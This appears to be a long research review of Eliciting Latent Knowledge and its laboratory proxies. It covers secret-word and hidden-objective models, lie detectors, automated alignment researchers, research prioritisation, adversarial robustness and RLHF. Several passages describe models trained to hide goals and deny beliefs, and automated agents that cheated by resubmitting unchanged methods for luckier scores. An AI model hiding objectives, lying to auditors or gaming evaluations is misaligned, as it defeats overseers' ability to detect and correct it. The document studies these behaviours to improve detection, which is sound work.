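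A tool that reads a model's activations may be less informative than it looks. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activations and answers from that. Its answers would then contain nothing that a person couldn't work out by reading the conversation. The Taboo models offer a way to rule this out, because their secret words exist only in their weights and can't come from the text. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), three models with different secret words processed identical text, and the tool gave three different answers. By the definition in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reading activations can beat reading the transcript only for secrets of this kind.

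One recent test used knowledge that no experimenter had planted. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether the model Qwen3-8B could work out a blogger's age group, the period of an old book, or the native language of someone writing in English. The researchers gave it either the text or a verbal description of four to eight of its own activations on that text. The model was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all 32 phrasings of the question. Ordinary training had apparently left information in the activations that the model did not use when asked directly. This is better evidence for latent knowledge than an experiment with a planted secret, although the researchers still needed an answer key to discover the knowledge.

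A secret word is also far simpler than a hidden goal. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues studied auditing as a game in which investigators look for an objective trained into a model. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues extended this to 56 models. Each model was given one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, by one of two methods, and was then trained in one of two ways not to confess it. An AI investigator talks to each model and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

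With an ordinary chat interface, guesses were right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which did not look inside the model, raised this to 58.0%. It had another AI write many varied openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text instead of replying as an assistant. Tools that read or alter activations helped less. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had gone through the milder training against confession, but made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Pushing the activations in a direction associated with honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%.

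Some tools produced accurate clues when tested alone but did not help the investigator, who ignored the clues or couldn't separate them from noise. AuditBench therefore tests whether whoever receives the evidence can use it, a bridging assumption that most ELK experiments don't test.

### The missing labels for belief

Testing a deception detector requires labeled examples of a model being deceptive and being honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that researchers don't yet have such examples, because the labels depend on what the model believes and is trying to do.

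A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned only a fixed response to a name, much as an opossum misleads predators by playing dead on instinct. The dangerous case is a model that, like a poker player bluffing, acts because of what its audience will come to believe. A detector that recognises one kind of deception might miss the other. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to vary what the model has reason to believe about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

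Many test cases may also be fiction. One prompt from MASK, a public benchmark for honesty, casts a model as a secret agent guarding documents under the White House after a security breach. When the president asks whether everything is safe, Gemini 2.5 Pro describes its own rigid posture and assures him that it is. MASK counts this as dishonest, though a novelist who wrote the same scene wouldn't be lying. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who was likely to have written such prompts, it very often answered that an AI researcher had.

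A prompt can also change what a model believes instead of making it lie. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept saying so under ordinary questioning. After the MASK prompts, however, a request to stop role-playing almost always made Gemini give its real identity again. A researcher who established the model's "true" belief in one conversation and labelled every contradiction a lie would have mislabelled the Qwen case.

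Smith and colleagues had hoped to avoid these problems by training a belief into a model and then assuming the model held it. But they can only check whether the training worked by using the same tests they would use for any other belief, and training the model to hide the belief makes those tests less reliable. Validating a lie detector this way therefore requires something close to a working lie detector already.

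Another workaround is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Smith and colleagues accept this as a source of labels for current models, which struggle to carry out complicated plans without writing them down. A future model might not need to write its plans down, and a detector tested only on written plans might then fail. Smith and colleagues object that nobody could currently tell whether detectors trained on simple cases work on strategic deception, but they don't claim that such detectors must fail.

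ARC could avoid this difficulty on paper by inventing a predictor and stipulating what it represented, but experimenters can't stipulate what a trained network knows. The difficulty is smaller for experiments scored against facts about the world, such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. A method that gives the right answer when every measurement is wrong is useful however "belief" is defined. But a failure is still ambiguous, because the method may have missed the model's knowledge or the model may have had none. Claims to have uncovered knowledge behind a model's wrong answers likewise depend on evidence that the model had that knowledge. This applies to *MechELK* (2026), which reports a 78.3% success rate for its own method.

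### Lie detectors on models with verified beliefs

In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving tried to supply better labels. They first surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide things, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to conceal. One, from *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models* (2025), a later paper by Cywiński and colleagues, was trained to treat the user as a woman and deny knowing the user's gender, but in new situations it assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

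Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models that state the hidden belief in their chain of thought but deny it in their answers. When one of them is asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it reasons that the user is female and uses feminine word endings. When asked directly about the user's gender, it says it has no information. On unfamiliar tasks where gender was relevant, the better of the two base models acted on the belief in 78% of cases.

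The researchers tested three detectors that use a model's activations or its answers to follow-up questions. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's success rates on lies and on honest answers, where 0.5 is chance. The detectors' median scores were between 0.81 and 0.85 when a prompt told the models to lie, but fell to 0.65, 0.52 and 0.50 on the models trained to lie. A fourth detector, an AI judge that reads the chain of thought, scored 0.82. Cooney and colleagues warn that this score is partly an artefact, because their labelling method kept only examples in which the chain of thought revealed the model's belief, which favours a detector that reads it.

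All four detectors did better on prompted lies with more capable models, across 31 models of up to a trillion parameters. It is unknown whether this also holds for trained lies. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors in an earlier benchmark often failed to transfer from one type of lie to another, especially when the lie could not be identified from the transcript.

Even the figures for simple lies can mislead. One earlier probe was reported to catch at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers. When Cooney and colleagues corrected an error in how its threshold was set, it caught 73.2%. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a lie. Among 100,000 answers, the corrected probe would catch about 73 lies and raise 999 false alarms, so about one alarm in 15 would be genuine. An auditor with time to follow up on the alarms might still find the probe useful, but its results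 would not support a claim that a particular model has no hidden goal.

Cooney and colleagues draw the same distinction. They think lie detectors could plausibly contribute to a wider audit, but they consider current methods far from able to support confident claims about what a model believes. A solution to ELK would have to support such claims about the facts that matter.

### Automated researchers and failures with a benchmark

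Progress has been much faster on failures that already have a score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten such failures to fix in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study from the AI company Anthropic. The failures included sycophancy, deception and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Teams of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small models. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one processor, and a run lasted up to 48 hours.

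For a given failure, the agents worked to improve three to five benchmarks at once. A method's score on each benchmark was its improvement over the untrained model, as a fraction of the largest improvement possible. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. An evaluator rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, and the agents never saw the test questions.

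The best methods improved results on all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark unknown to the agents, in nearly all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues compared the agents' methods with ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents did better on all seven failures for which people had submitted ideas. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers. The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

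In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, close to the released model's 72%. This is modest evidence that solving ELK can be put off while weaker AIs do alignment research. But Chen and colleagues contrast these tasks with ELK, which they class as hard to supervise because no benchmark can determine whether a solution works.

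Success on stated failures can be evidence about unstated ones if the same fix covers both. The results on unseen tests show that the agents did more than memorise benchmarks, but those tests measured the same named failures in other ways. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, their methods didn't generalise even that far. Several independent measurements of a failure therefore seem important for fixing it, and no such measurements exist for a failure that nobody has described.

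Let f be the share of total risk that comes from failures with good benchmarks, and r the fraction of that share that the fixes remove. If the fixes affect nothing else, total risk falls by f × r. With r = 0.85, the reduction is 77% if f is 0.9 and 8.5% if f is 0.1. The study measures something related to r in small models but provides almost no evidence about f. The assumption that other failures stay the same is also doubtful. Chen and colleagues note that fixing one failure can worsen another, so they made Claude Sonnet 5 address all ten together, but that precaution can't be applied to failures that aren't on the list.

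Even when a study states which failure it targets, that failure may not be quite the one that matters. The study defines deception as stating, under pressure, something the model privately knows to be false, and cites MASK as an example benchmark. If many MASK prompts lead to role play, a model could improve its score by becoming less willing to role-play, without becoming less likely to deceive anyone in earnest.

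The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Chen and colleagues could catch this because they had written down the rules and could check the code and the agents' reasoning against them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on tasks people can't supervise well could contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. People could then be falsely confident in the results. Anthropic has acknowledged a related gap in its own testing, which gave no warning of the misalignment behind its 2026 cybersecurity incidents.

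Developers could set automated researchers to work on the reduced versions of ELK, since most of them also have scores. This would probably produce better probes and tools for reading activations. The table shows how much a complete success on each task would justify.

| Reduced task | Result so far | Difference from ELK | What success would license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find true answers in activations without labels (Burns and colleagues) | 71.2% accuracy, but Farquhar and colleagues showed that the method can track irrelevant features | People know all the answers, and nothing in the method singles out truth | Activations can hold usable answers that the output lacks |
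| Detect a stolen diamond when all measurements look good (Roger and colleagues) | Better than simple baselines on most datasets, below the maximum | People wrote the tampering and can understand it | Trusted easy cases can expose known kinds of tampering |
| Recover correct answers from a model with planted errors (Mallen and colleagues) | 75% of the gap recovered on harder questions | Errors follow a simple rule, and a name in the prompt triggers them | Honest reporting can extend from easy questions to somewhat harder ones |
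| Read a secret word from activations (Karvonen and colleagues) | Recovered in several experiments, sometimes also by simple questioning | The secret is one word, which the experimenter chose | Readers of activations can find facts that no transcript contains |
| Identify a hidden behaviour in ten guesses (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 58.0% with the best tool, which does not read activations | The behaviour is planted and people can describe it | Auditors can find hidden behaviours of similar kinds |
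| Detect lies by models with verified beliefs (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.50 to 0.65 without the chain of thought, 0.82 with it | The belief must be visible somewhere for researchers to verify it | Detectors can support an audit of models that lie in similar ways |
| Reduce ten failures that have benchmarks (Chen and colleagues) | All ten improved, including on unseen tests | A score determines success, and no hidden knowledge has to be recovered | AI agents can reduce failures that people have already learned to measure |

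## Evidence that researchers choose problems for their tractability

Working on the laboratory versions of ELK may be the best way to approach the full problem. It may also be an example of the streetlight effect, if researchers chose these versions because they yield results, whether or not the results help solve the full problem. There is little direct evidence about how alignment researchers choose problems, but such choices are better documented in genetics and an older branch of machine learning.

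### How easy problems could crowd out hard ones

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth, who also worked on natural latents, argues that most alignment researchers work on easy problems and neglect those most likely to determine whether humanity survives. He thinks this happens mainly through selection. He imagines two newcomers with computer science degrees. One spends a few months on ELK, comes to understand why it is hard, realises she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. The other spends the same months on debate and produces small but tangible results. He stays because he feels he is making progress and funders can see his output.

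Some invented numbers show how strong this selection could be. Suppose 100 people start on a hard problem and 100 on an easy one, and each year 60% of the first group and 10% of the second leave the field. After three years, about 6 people remain on the hard problem and 73 on the easy one. The easy problem now has 92% of the remaining researchers, although nobody preferred it at the start. The calculation doesn't depend on how important either problem is. Wentworth acknowledges this and says the easy problems could be the right ones under his model.

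Wentworth also thinks that people flinch from hard problems. A third newcomer studies ELK until she notices that tampering with the sensors could make a failure undetectable, so that nobody could learn from it or use it in training. She briefly wonders whether the problem could be solved without reliable feedback from the sensors, which Wentworth considers her first thought about the core of ELK. She sees nowhere to begin and within seconds turns back to something easier. Later she may say that she needed a simplifying assumption, or that near-term AIs will solve the rest. Most often, he thinks, she never asks whether solving the easier problem would help, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

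Wentworth argues that recruitment makes this worse. Many newcomers come through student clubs linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. He believes that progress on the hard problems takes roughly the ability of a physics postdoc, which most of these students lack. He would recruit physicists and have them form a mostly separate community. He also suspects that AI companies select among theories of safety, because a chief executive who wants to win the race to build powerful AI will favour the theory that gives the least reason not to race.

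Much of this is factual and could be checked against career and grant records, which would show how long people stay with each problem, whether those without visible results lose their funding, and where recruits come from. *The Field of AI Alignment* contains no such data. Its claim that the popular work misses the real bottlenecks is a judgement about which problems are hard and necessary. Even if career records confirmed the whole selection story, they would not show that debate was a worse choice than ELK. Wentworth mostly takes this judgement for granted and refers readers to other essays for the arguments. Soares has made a similar complaint about alignment plans.

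Wentworth's example of a hard problem that people abandon is ELK, which ARC had stated as precisely as it could. His complaint is therefore about easy problems, and a precisely stated problem can still be hard. The complaint applies more naturally to the reduced versions of ELK, in which someone always has the reliable feedback that his third newcomer tried to do without.

### Replies from other alignment researchers

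One critic replied that what Wentworth calls streetlighting is often a sensible preference for tractable problems, which does harm only when people stop considering relevance. The mathematician George Pólya recommended adding an assumption or solving an easier version first when a problem is hard, though this may look like flinching. The critic also thought that many of the supposed core problems are not yet problems that anyone can work on. For example, "People cannot tell from an AI's output whether its consequences will be good" is an observation, not a task like proving Fermat's last theorem or making a model behave as if it had never seen certain training data. On this view, progress comes from methods that solve well-defined tasks and would also be useful in a plan for aligning much more capable AIs.

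That second condition requires the problem to be relevant, so anyone who gives this reply still has to argue that it is. But the reply does show that a problem isn't a good choice just because someone calls it central.

Nobody knows in advance which problem is central. Christiano published 27 disagreements with the account of AI risk given by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. If leading theorists disagree this much, many of them must be wrong, and a researcher who refuses to give up a supposedly central problem may spend years on something irrelevant. The critic's example was decision theory, which he thought had once taken up about 30% of alignment researchers' time, though he was unsure of the figure. He suspected that this focus was partly a streetlight effect. As he understood it, MIRI believed that several problems needed solving and worked most on the one it could best hire people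 for. If so, researchers can choose abstract problems for convenience as easily as experimental ones.

Another reply drew on the history of AI. For years, some language and vision researchers dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matchers that brought nobody closer to real intelligence. Scaling up these networks then achieved more than direct attempts to build intelligence had, even though most papers in the field contributed nothing. A field can therefore advance quickly even when most of its work is useless, and progress on a hard problem may not look like progress at first.

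Wentworth answered that the most popular alignment work is useless. He proposed asking whether a result would still matter once somebody had solved the rest of the problem, since solving the rest would probably change several other things in unpredictable ways. He conceded that interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, might be on track to handle the core problems if researchers had about ten times as much time as they seem to have. But he dismissed four other lines of research, including methods for overseeing more capable AIs, as basically useless for aligning AIs significantly smarter than people.

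He made his best point in a later exchange. Researchers often told him that their work might be a useful part of a larger solution. He replied that fitting into a solution whose other parts are unknown is a difficult design constraint, and that they had not done the work to meet it. He was asking for the bridging assumptions. That is a reasonable request, since the debate safety case partly meets it by stating what else would have to be true, but it doesn't justify dismissing every tractable problem.

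Other participants complained that critics like Wentworth repeat the general objection without applying it to the details of particular papers. Wentworth doubted that doing so would lead to useful research, so the discussion did little to settle whether any given project was relevant. One participant who shared his concerns expected the field to solve alignment eventually by working on easy problems and correcting its course, but thought this would take far too long. The disagreement is therefore about how much time is left as well as which problems to choose.

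They also disagreed about the remedy. The first critic pointed out that the typical participant in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, now has a physics doctorate or professional technical experience. If most researchers are still streetlighting, as Wentworth believes, recruiting more physicists may not help. The critic would change the incentives instead, for example by paying more to people whose progress is hard for outsiders to see.

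### What genetics shows about neglected options

In Wentworth's account, newcomers neglect the hard problem because they flinch from it or give up. In the model that Hoelzemann and colleagues use, a group can neglect its best option even if every member reasons correctly.

In one of their examples, five people choose among five projects, each worth 0, 6 or 15 with probabilities of 70%, 10% and 20%. They choose twice, and before the second choice they see what the first choices were worth. People who pick the same project each receive its full value. Suppose that everyone knows from the start that one project is worth 6. An unknown project is worth 3.6 on average, so whoever tries one first gives up 2.4. But there is a 20% chance that it is worth 15, in which case all five people can gain 9 by choosing it in the second round. That possibility is worth

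0.2 × 9 = 1.8

to each of them. Exploring costs the explorer 2.4 and returns 1.8, a net loss of 0.6. For the group, it returns 5 × 1.8 = 9, a net gain of 6.6. Nobody explores, and everyone ends up with 12. If they had known nothing about any project, they would have spread out, found a project worth 15 about two-thirds of the time, and ended up with 14.6 each on average.

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested this with 180 people, who played in groups of five and looked for gems hidden in five mountains. Some groups saw at the start which mountain held a ruby, the gem of middle value. In rounds that contained a diamond, these groups were 56 percentage points less likely to find it than groups that saw nothing, and they earned about 5% less overall. Showing groups the location of a topaz, the least valuable gem, made no significant difference. The ruby's effect weakened when only three people could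 profit from the same mountain and disappeared when only one could.

The genetics data follow a similar pattern. In 1982, researchers found a moderate link between the gene APOA1 and Tangier disease, which causes extremely low HDL cholesterol. They concentrated on that lead and didn't identify the true cause, a different gene, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, an inherited disease of the colon, found only weak leads, so researchers searched more widely and found the cause in 1991.

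The 16-percentage-point gap in breakthroughs mentioned earlier is between diseases that had a moderately promising gene by 2000 and those that had only weak leads. Its size is uncertain, because the paper's main regression shows about 11 points. The paper also gives the average delay to a breakthrough as 2.8 years in one place and 1.7 in another. The June 2025 version had not been peer reviewed.

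Diseases with moderate early leads might be harder to explain. To address this, Hoelzemann and colleagues used the fact that scientists tend to study a human gene earlier if mice have a matching one, because mouse experiments are cheaper. For some diseases, more of these genes happen to be moderately relevant, which makes a distracting early lead more likely. Estimates based on this difference also showed fewer breakthroughs and longer delays. This supports a causal interpretation, as long as these genes don't affect breakthroughs in some other way.

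The model also shows when staying with the known option is right. If the chance of finding a project worth 15 were 5% instead of 20%, and worthless projects were correspondingly more common, the first explorer would give up 4.65 to provide the group with a benefit worth only

5 × 0.05 × 9 = 2.25.

For alignment, this means the whole field may do better to work on debate if a solution to ELK is very unlikely or would add little to what debate can provide. Wentworth's recommendation requires the hard problems to be valuable and to be soluble often enough to justify the attempts. In the original example, a funder could persuade somebody to explore by paying slightly more than 0.6, and the same reasoning supports paying researchers whose progress is hard to see. But funders have trouble telling these researchers from those making no progress, as discussed later.

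In the experiment, everyone sees what a gem is worth once somebody has found it, but alignment researchers may not learn the value of a result for years. They could therefore mistake a worthless project for one of middling value. This could make the streetlight effect worse than in the experiment, and it also makes the effect harder to detect.

In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) tried to predict how many publications each human gene had received. They first used only 15 physical, chemical and biological properties, such as a gene's length and how much of its product cells contain. Scientists had suspected all 15 of affecting how easily traditional methods could study a gene. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the actual publication counts, where 1 would mean that the predicted order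 was perfect. A larger model that also included the number of publications about matching genes in other organisms reached 0.87.

Importance also mattered. The most-studied genes were three to five times as likely to show signs of medical importance, but they received 13 times as much attention as the least-studied ones. A model based on the genes' properties and the history of research on them predicted funding from the US National Institutes of Health with a correlation of 0.70. Adding what was known about each gene's role in disease raised the correlation only to 0.73, and a model using that knowledge alone reached 0.43. Even grants meant for exploratory research mostly supported work on genes already well studied.

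This is good evidence that importance isn't the only thing that guides researchers and funders, but it doesn't cleanly separate importance from convenience. For example, one of the 15 properties is sensitivity to mutations, which Stoeger and colleagues also treat as a sign of importance.

Better instruments have not removed the imbalance. Genome-wide experiments examine thousands of genes at once and often produce evidence that little-studied genes matter. According to *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, researchers then drop many of these genes when they summarise and write up their results. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* describes similar neglect early in the pandemic, though the importance of the neglected genes was not yet known. If alignment is similar, a new method that identifies an important hard problem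 might not be enough to get people to work on it.

### A precise problem that matched few real threats

Machine learning provides a closer parallel to ELK. In 2013, researchers reported that they could make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing it so slightly that people saw no difference. Others turned this into a game with exact rules. The attacker receives a correctly labelled image x and may add any change δ no larger than ε. For instance, the rules may allow each pixel value to change by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. The attacker looks for the change that maximises the classifier's error L on the correct label y:

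max L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The defender tries to build a classifier that gives the right answer even then. Anyone with a data set could measure a defence's success rate, so papers were easy to compare.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted well over fifty recent papers that used rules limiting attackers to small changes. Many presented their work as a contribution to security. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need to make unnoticeable changes, and found no compelling case. A popular example was someone who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. That person could more easily knock the sign over or put a bag over it, and a safe car must cope with missing signs anyway. Actual attackers don't limit themselves to small changes. Spammers design images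 from scratch, and people who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen, which their viewers tolerate.

The limit on the size of a change was also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole image by one pixel is barely visible, but for most images it counts as a large change.

The researchers who introduced the size limit intended it as a toy problem and hoped that a solution would carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues tested this hope on the best defence for a standard set of handwritten digits, a defence that nobody had broken under the usual rules. When they changed the background of each image but left the digit easy to read, the defence failed every time. Drawing a randomly placed line across the image also defeated it, after a median of six attempts. The assumption that a solution would carry over, which had made the toy problem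 seem relevant, was therefore false for the best available solution.

Many defences increased the number of mistakes on ordinary images. This could make a system less secure, because an attacker who submitted unaltered pictures until the classifier got one wrong would succeed sooner. Ian Goodfellow, who helped introduce the toy problem and was one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagreed with part of this argument. He said the number of ordinary mistakes matters less for security than whether an attacker can find and repeat them easily. He also defended work on small changes as basic research that might reveal how neural networks function and later help with security.

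*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that robustness measures a kind of progress that ordinary accuracy misses, because small changes can reduce a classifier that outperforms people on ordinary images to random guessing, while people are far less affected. This is a good scientific reason to study the problem, but it doesn't establish that a solution would stop real attacks. Organisations that used machine learning seem to have had similar doubts. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most of them knew about adversarial examples but said the field "looks futuristic".

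Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a group that includes leading researchers in the field, say in *Position* that the toy problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. They worry that the field has since moved to language models, where its problems are vaguer. For example, a jailbreak succeeds if it makes a model produce something harmful, but "harmful" has no formal definition. The attacker can write anything, and in some studies can also retrain the model. Researchers often use another language model to judge the output, and that judge can be wrong or can itself be attacked.

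Rando and colleagues accept that demonstrating an attack on a vaguely defined system can be valuable when the danger is clear. But for scientific understanding, they recommend formal, well-defined subproblems because these let researchers compare methods and build on earlier results. They add that researchers who can't make progress on a carefully limited problem have little hope of solving the broader one.

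This inference holds when the toy problem is part of the broader one, as it is here. A classifier that withstands every change that leaves an image recognisable must also withstand small changes. But attackers who are free to make larger changes will make them, so solving the toy problem completely would still remove little risk. Rando et al. and Gilmer et al. can therefore both be right.

The exact rules were still useful, mainly because they exposed mistakes and so stopped people from believing that they had solved the problem. In three papers, critics showed that a total of 18 proposed defences were weaker than their inventors had reported. Such refutations are harder to produce for language models, because nobody can search systematically for the strongest attack.

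Small-perturbation robustness was easy to state, measure and publish papers about, but it has been extremely hard to solve. Researchers may therefore choose a problem because they can measure their work on it, even if they have little prospect of solving it. Complaints about streetlighting tend to treat being easy to study and being easy to solve as the same quality.

### Telling a streetlight effect from sensible prioritisation

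A researcher who weighs importance against tractability and one who cares only about tractability may both choose to work on debate. But if somebody refuted the argument connecting debate to safety while the work was still producing results, the first researcher would consider leaving and the second would stay.

Research on adversarial examples is a partial test of whether researchers choose problems for their tractability, because many of them left a precise problem for vaguer ones. Rando and colleagues discuss the view that the field had finally decided to confront real security problems. If so, its researchers were willing to give up some tractability for relevance, which we would not expect if they chose problems only for tractability. But language models were becoming important for many other reasons, so the move to studying them is weak evidence about researchers' motives.

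A broader test would compare how much effort different problems receive with separate ratings of their importance and tractability. In the simplest version,

effort = a × importance + b × tractability.

If a is near zero and b is large, researchers are choosing problems for tractability alone. If both are positive, they are weighing importance and tractability, though perhaps badly. Stoeger and colleagues could attempt something similar because geneticists have evidence of a gene's importance that doesn't depend on its popularity, such as the effects of mutations that disable it.

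For alignment, the nearest substitute is expert opinion. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's 2025 expert survey rated importance and tractability separately. Such ratings are useful, but they would need to be combined with figures for the time and money spent on each problem. Experts may also rate a problem as important because they already work on it, which would make a streetlight effect look like sensible prioritisation. Asking experts to rate only problems outside their own specialty would reduce this bias, but they would know less about the problems they rated.

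Asking people why they stopped working on hard problems would also help. Somebody who leaves ELK after finding an argument that it is insoluble has learned something that should influence others, unlike somebody who leaves because a grant ran out before there was anything to publish. Wentworth's selection story predicts many departures of the second kind.

A research group can make its choices easier to judge by saying in advance how an easier problem should lead back to the original one. ARC has done this for random networks with its comparison to a proof by induction. If ARC's estimators became good enough for random networks and ARC kept improving them without attempting trained networks, a drift towards easy problems would explain this better than a sensible order of work would.

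## What deployed systems show about solved and unsolved subproblems

Researchers never solved the toy problem of small changes to images that make models misclassify them, so people still disagree about how a solution would affect real systems. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its behaviour, began as work on a narrow alignment problem. Researchers largely solved that problem, and AI companies then used the method in their products.

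### The problem that RLHF solved

Paul Christiano writes in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train an AI on expensive human evaluations. Christiano, who worked at OpenAI before founding ARC, wanted to show that an AI could learn from a practical amount of human feedback. He considered using a program in place of the human judges, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real people would be more convincing.

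In the standard method, a person sees two samples of an AI's behaviour and picks the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices by giving each sample a score r, so that

P(the person prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is about 73%. The AI then trains on the reward model's scores, so people have to judge only a small part of what it does.

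Christiano calls the first project, published in 2017, surprisingly successful. His colleagues finished a version for language models in 2019, and a later team put the method into production. This work solved the problem of cost, but two difficulties that Christiano had recognised in 2015 remained. First, people find it hard to judge the consequences of an AI's actions, which ELK was meant to help with. Second, an AI that behaves well until it can do serious damage may then act too fast for anyone to correct it.

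### Whether the solution reduced risk

Christiano defends the work on RLHF by arguing that researchers needed a basic method that worked before they could study how it fails, and that few people would have cared about the speculative failures of a method nobody had built. This defence doesn't depend on RLHF being safe. Debate and recursive reward modelling also reuse RLHF's central component, a reward learned from an expensive overseer. The result also helped set priorities, because much of the earlier alignment research would have been necessary only if learning from feedback had required far too much data.

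Christiano's critics reply that a model that does what people ask is easier to sell. One argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's success was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was built for conversation and easy to use, at a time when the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He expected that training on examples of good dialogue, without RLHF, would have had a very similar effect.

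Christiano and the critic came closer once they used the same units. The critic put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while the critic guessed closer to eight to sixteen. The critic also credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make its share at least four to eight weeks. Christiano guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI accounted for a few days.

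The critic believed that Microsoft had trained its Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, without RLHF, and considered it too badly behaved to be a viable product. If so, RLHF was commercially important. But the critic was guessing about the training, and others in the discussion thought Microsoft had done it poorly. Sydney repeated itself in ways that some earlier models trained without RLHF did not.

Christiano also argues that somebody else would have developed RLHF before long. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, another critic replied that in that case the work was neutral at best, and that it was harmful if nobody else would have done it. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He is right, but if others would have done the work anyway, that reduces the benefits he can claim as well as the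 harms. His defence therefore holds only if the early start was worth more to safety research than to commerce.

He concedes that his work on RLHF was worth less than he had hoped. Most of the research meant to follow it, such as debate, did not work well on models like GPT-3. He had expected interesting results from models about a hundredth of the size that proved necessary. He thinks the most compelling argument that his work had little impact is that researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on methods suited to small models.

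Critics also say that RLHF hides problems, because it trains models to avoid what looks bad to people and leaves behaviour that only looks good. Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without it, or with deliberately weak overseers, to study such failures. He also doubts that visible faults would have forced companies to find deeper solutions, since they had other superficial fixes. Neither side estimated how much risk the follow-up research removed, so agreeing on the number of weeks would not settle whether RLHF did more good than harm. Christiano himself rejects the idea that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment.

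### When solving a visible problem brings deployment forward

Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) generalises the complaint about lost time. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it well enough that they would probably not deploy an AI, or allow its deployment, until the problem was solved. An AI that helps terrorists make biological weapons on request is a legible problem. An illegible problem is obscure or easy to overlook, so leaders and policymakers may allow deployment before it is solved. Dai's list, *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), includes the danger that AIs will make catastrophic philosophical errors because nobody has made them competent at philosophy.

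If leaders wait only for the legible problems to be solved, solving them sooner brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety requires solving one problem of each kind. Researchers will solve the legible problem in ten years, or in six with extra effort. The chance that somebody has solved the illegible problem starts at zero and rises by five percentage points a year. If developers deploy as soon as the legible problem is solved, the extra effort reduces the chance of a safe deployment from 50% to 30%.

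But if developers will deploy in year six whatever happens, the same effort raises the chance of safety from zero to 30%. Let w be the probability that they wait. The effort then changes the chance of safety by

w × (0.3 − 0.5) + (1 − w) × (0.3 − 0) = 0.3 − 0.5w,

so it does good if w is below 0.6 and harm if w is above it. Making the second problem legible would persuade developers who wait to hold off until researchers had solved both. This is why Dai considers it almost as good as solving the problem. It would do nothing to stop developers who don't wait.

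Several readers thought w was low. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". Dai replied that the argument still holds for any problem that would delay deployment. With that restriction, it counts against fewer projects. One reader doubted, for example, that Anthropic would ever delay a model because of flaws in its model spec, the document describing how the model should behave. If that reader is right, improving the document would not bring deployment forward and might make the model safer.

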